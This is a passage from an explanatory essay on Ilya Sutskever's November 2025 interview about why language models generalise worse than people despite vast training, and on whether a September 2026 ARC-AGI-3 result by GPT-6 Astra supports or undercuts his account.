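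Sutskever's explanation is that companies can first train a model on all the text they have, but must then choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. He suspects that they take their ideas for these tasks from the public tests on which they want good scores. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, only more so.

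The sample-efficiency complaint about OpenAI Five now also applies to models with broad training. Sutskever added that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same kind of mistakes. Patel suggested that pretraining might not generalize much and might simply contain the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in almost any subject. Sutskever left the question open, saying it is very hard to tell how a model uses its training data, since any given mistake could come from a subject that the data happened to cover thinly.

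Ilya Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. He puts the age of scaling at roughly 2020 to 2025 and thinks new ideas will matter more now. He has a business interest in this view, since he founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He gave no measurements to back his comparison with people. He also said that companies now reportedly use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but his source was what people say on Twitter.

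The clearest measurement since then points the other way. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, a test that Chollet helped design to measure the efficiency he had asked for in 2019. This result would be very hard to produce with a table of past situations, because the games are private and come without instructions. But Astra's score depended heavily on the software that carried its reasoning from one turn to the next, and the format of the games had been public for months before Astra's release. The result would still fit Sutskever's account if the developer had prepared the model with similar puzzles. His account predicts that a model will do much worse on a kind of task for which nobody prepared it, and a test whose format developers already know can't fully check that.
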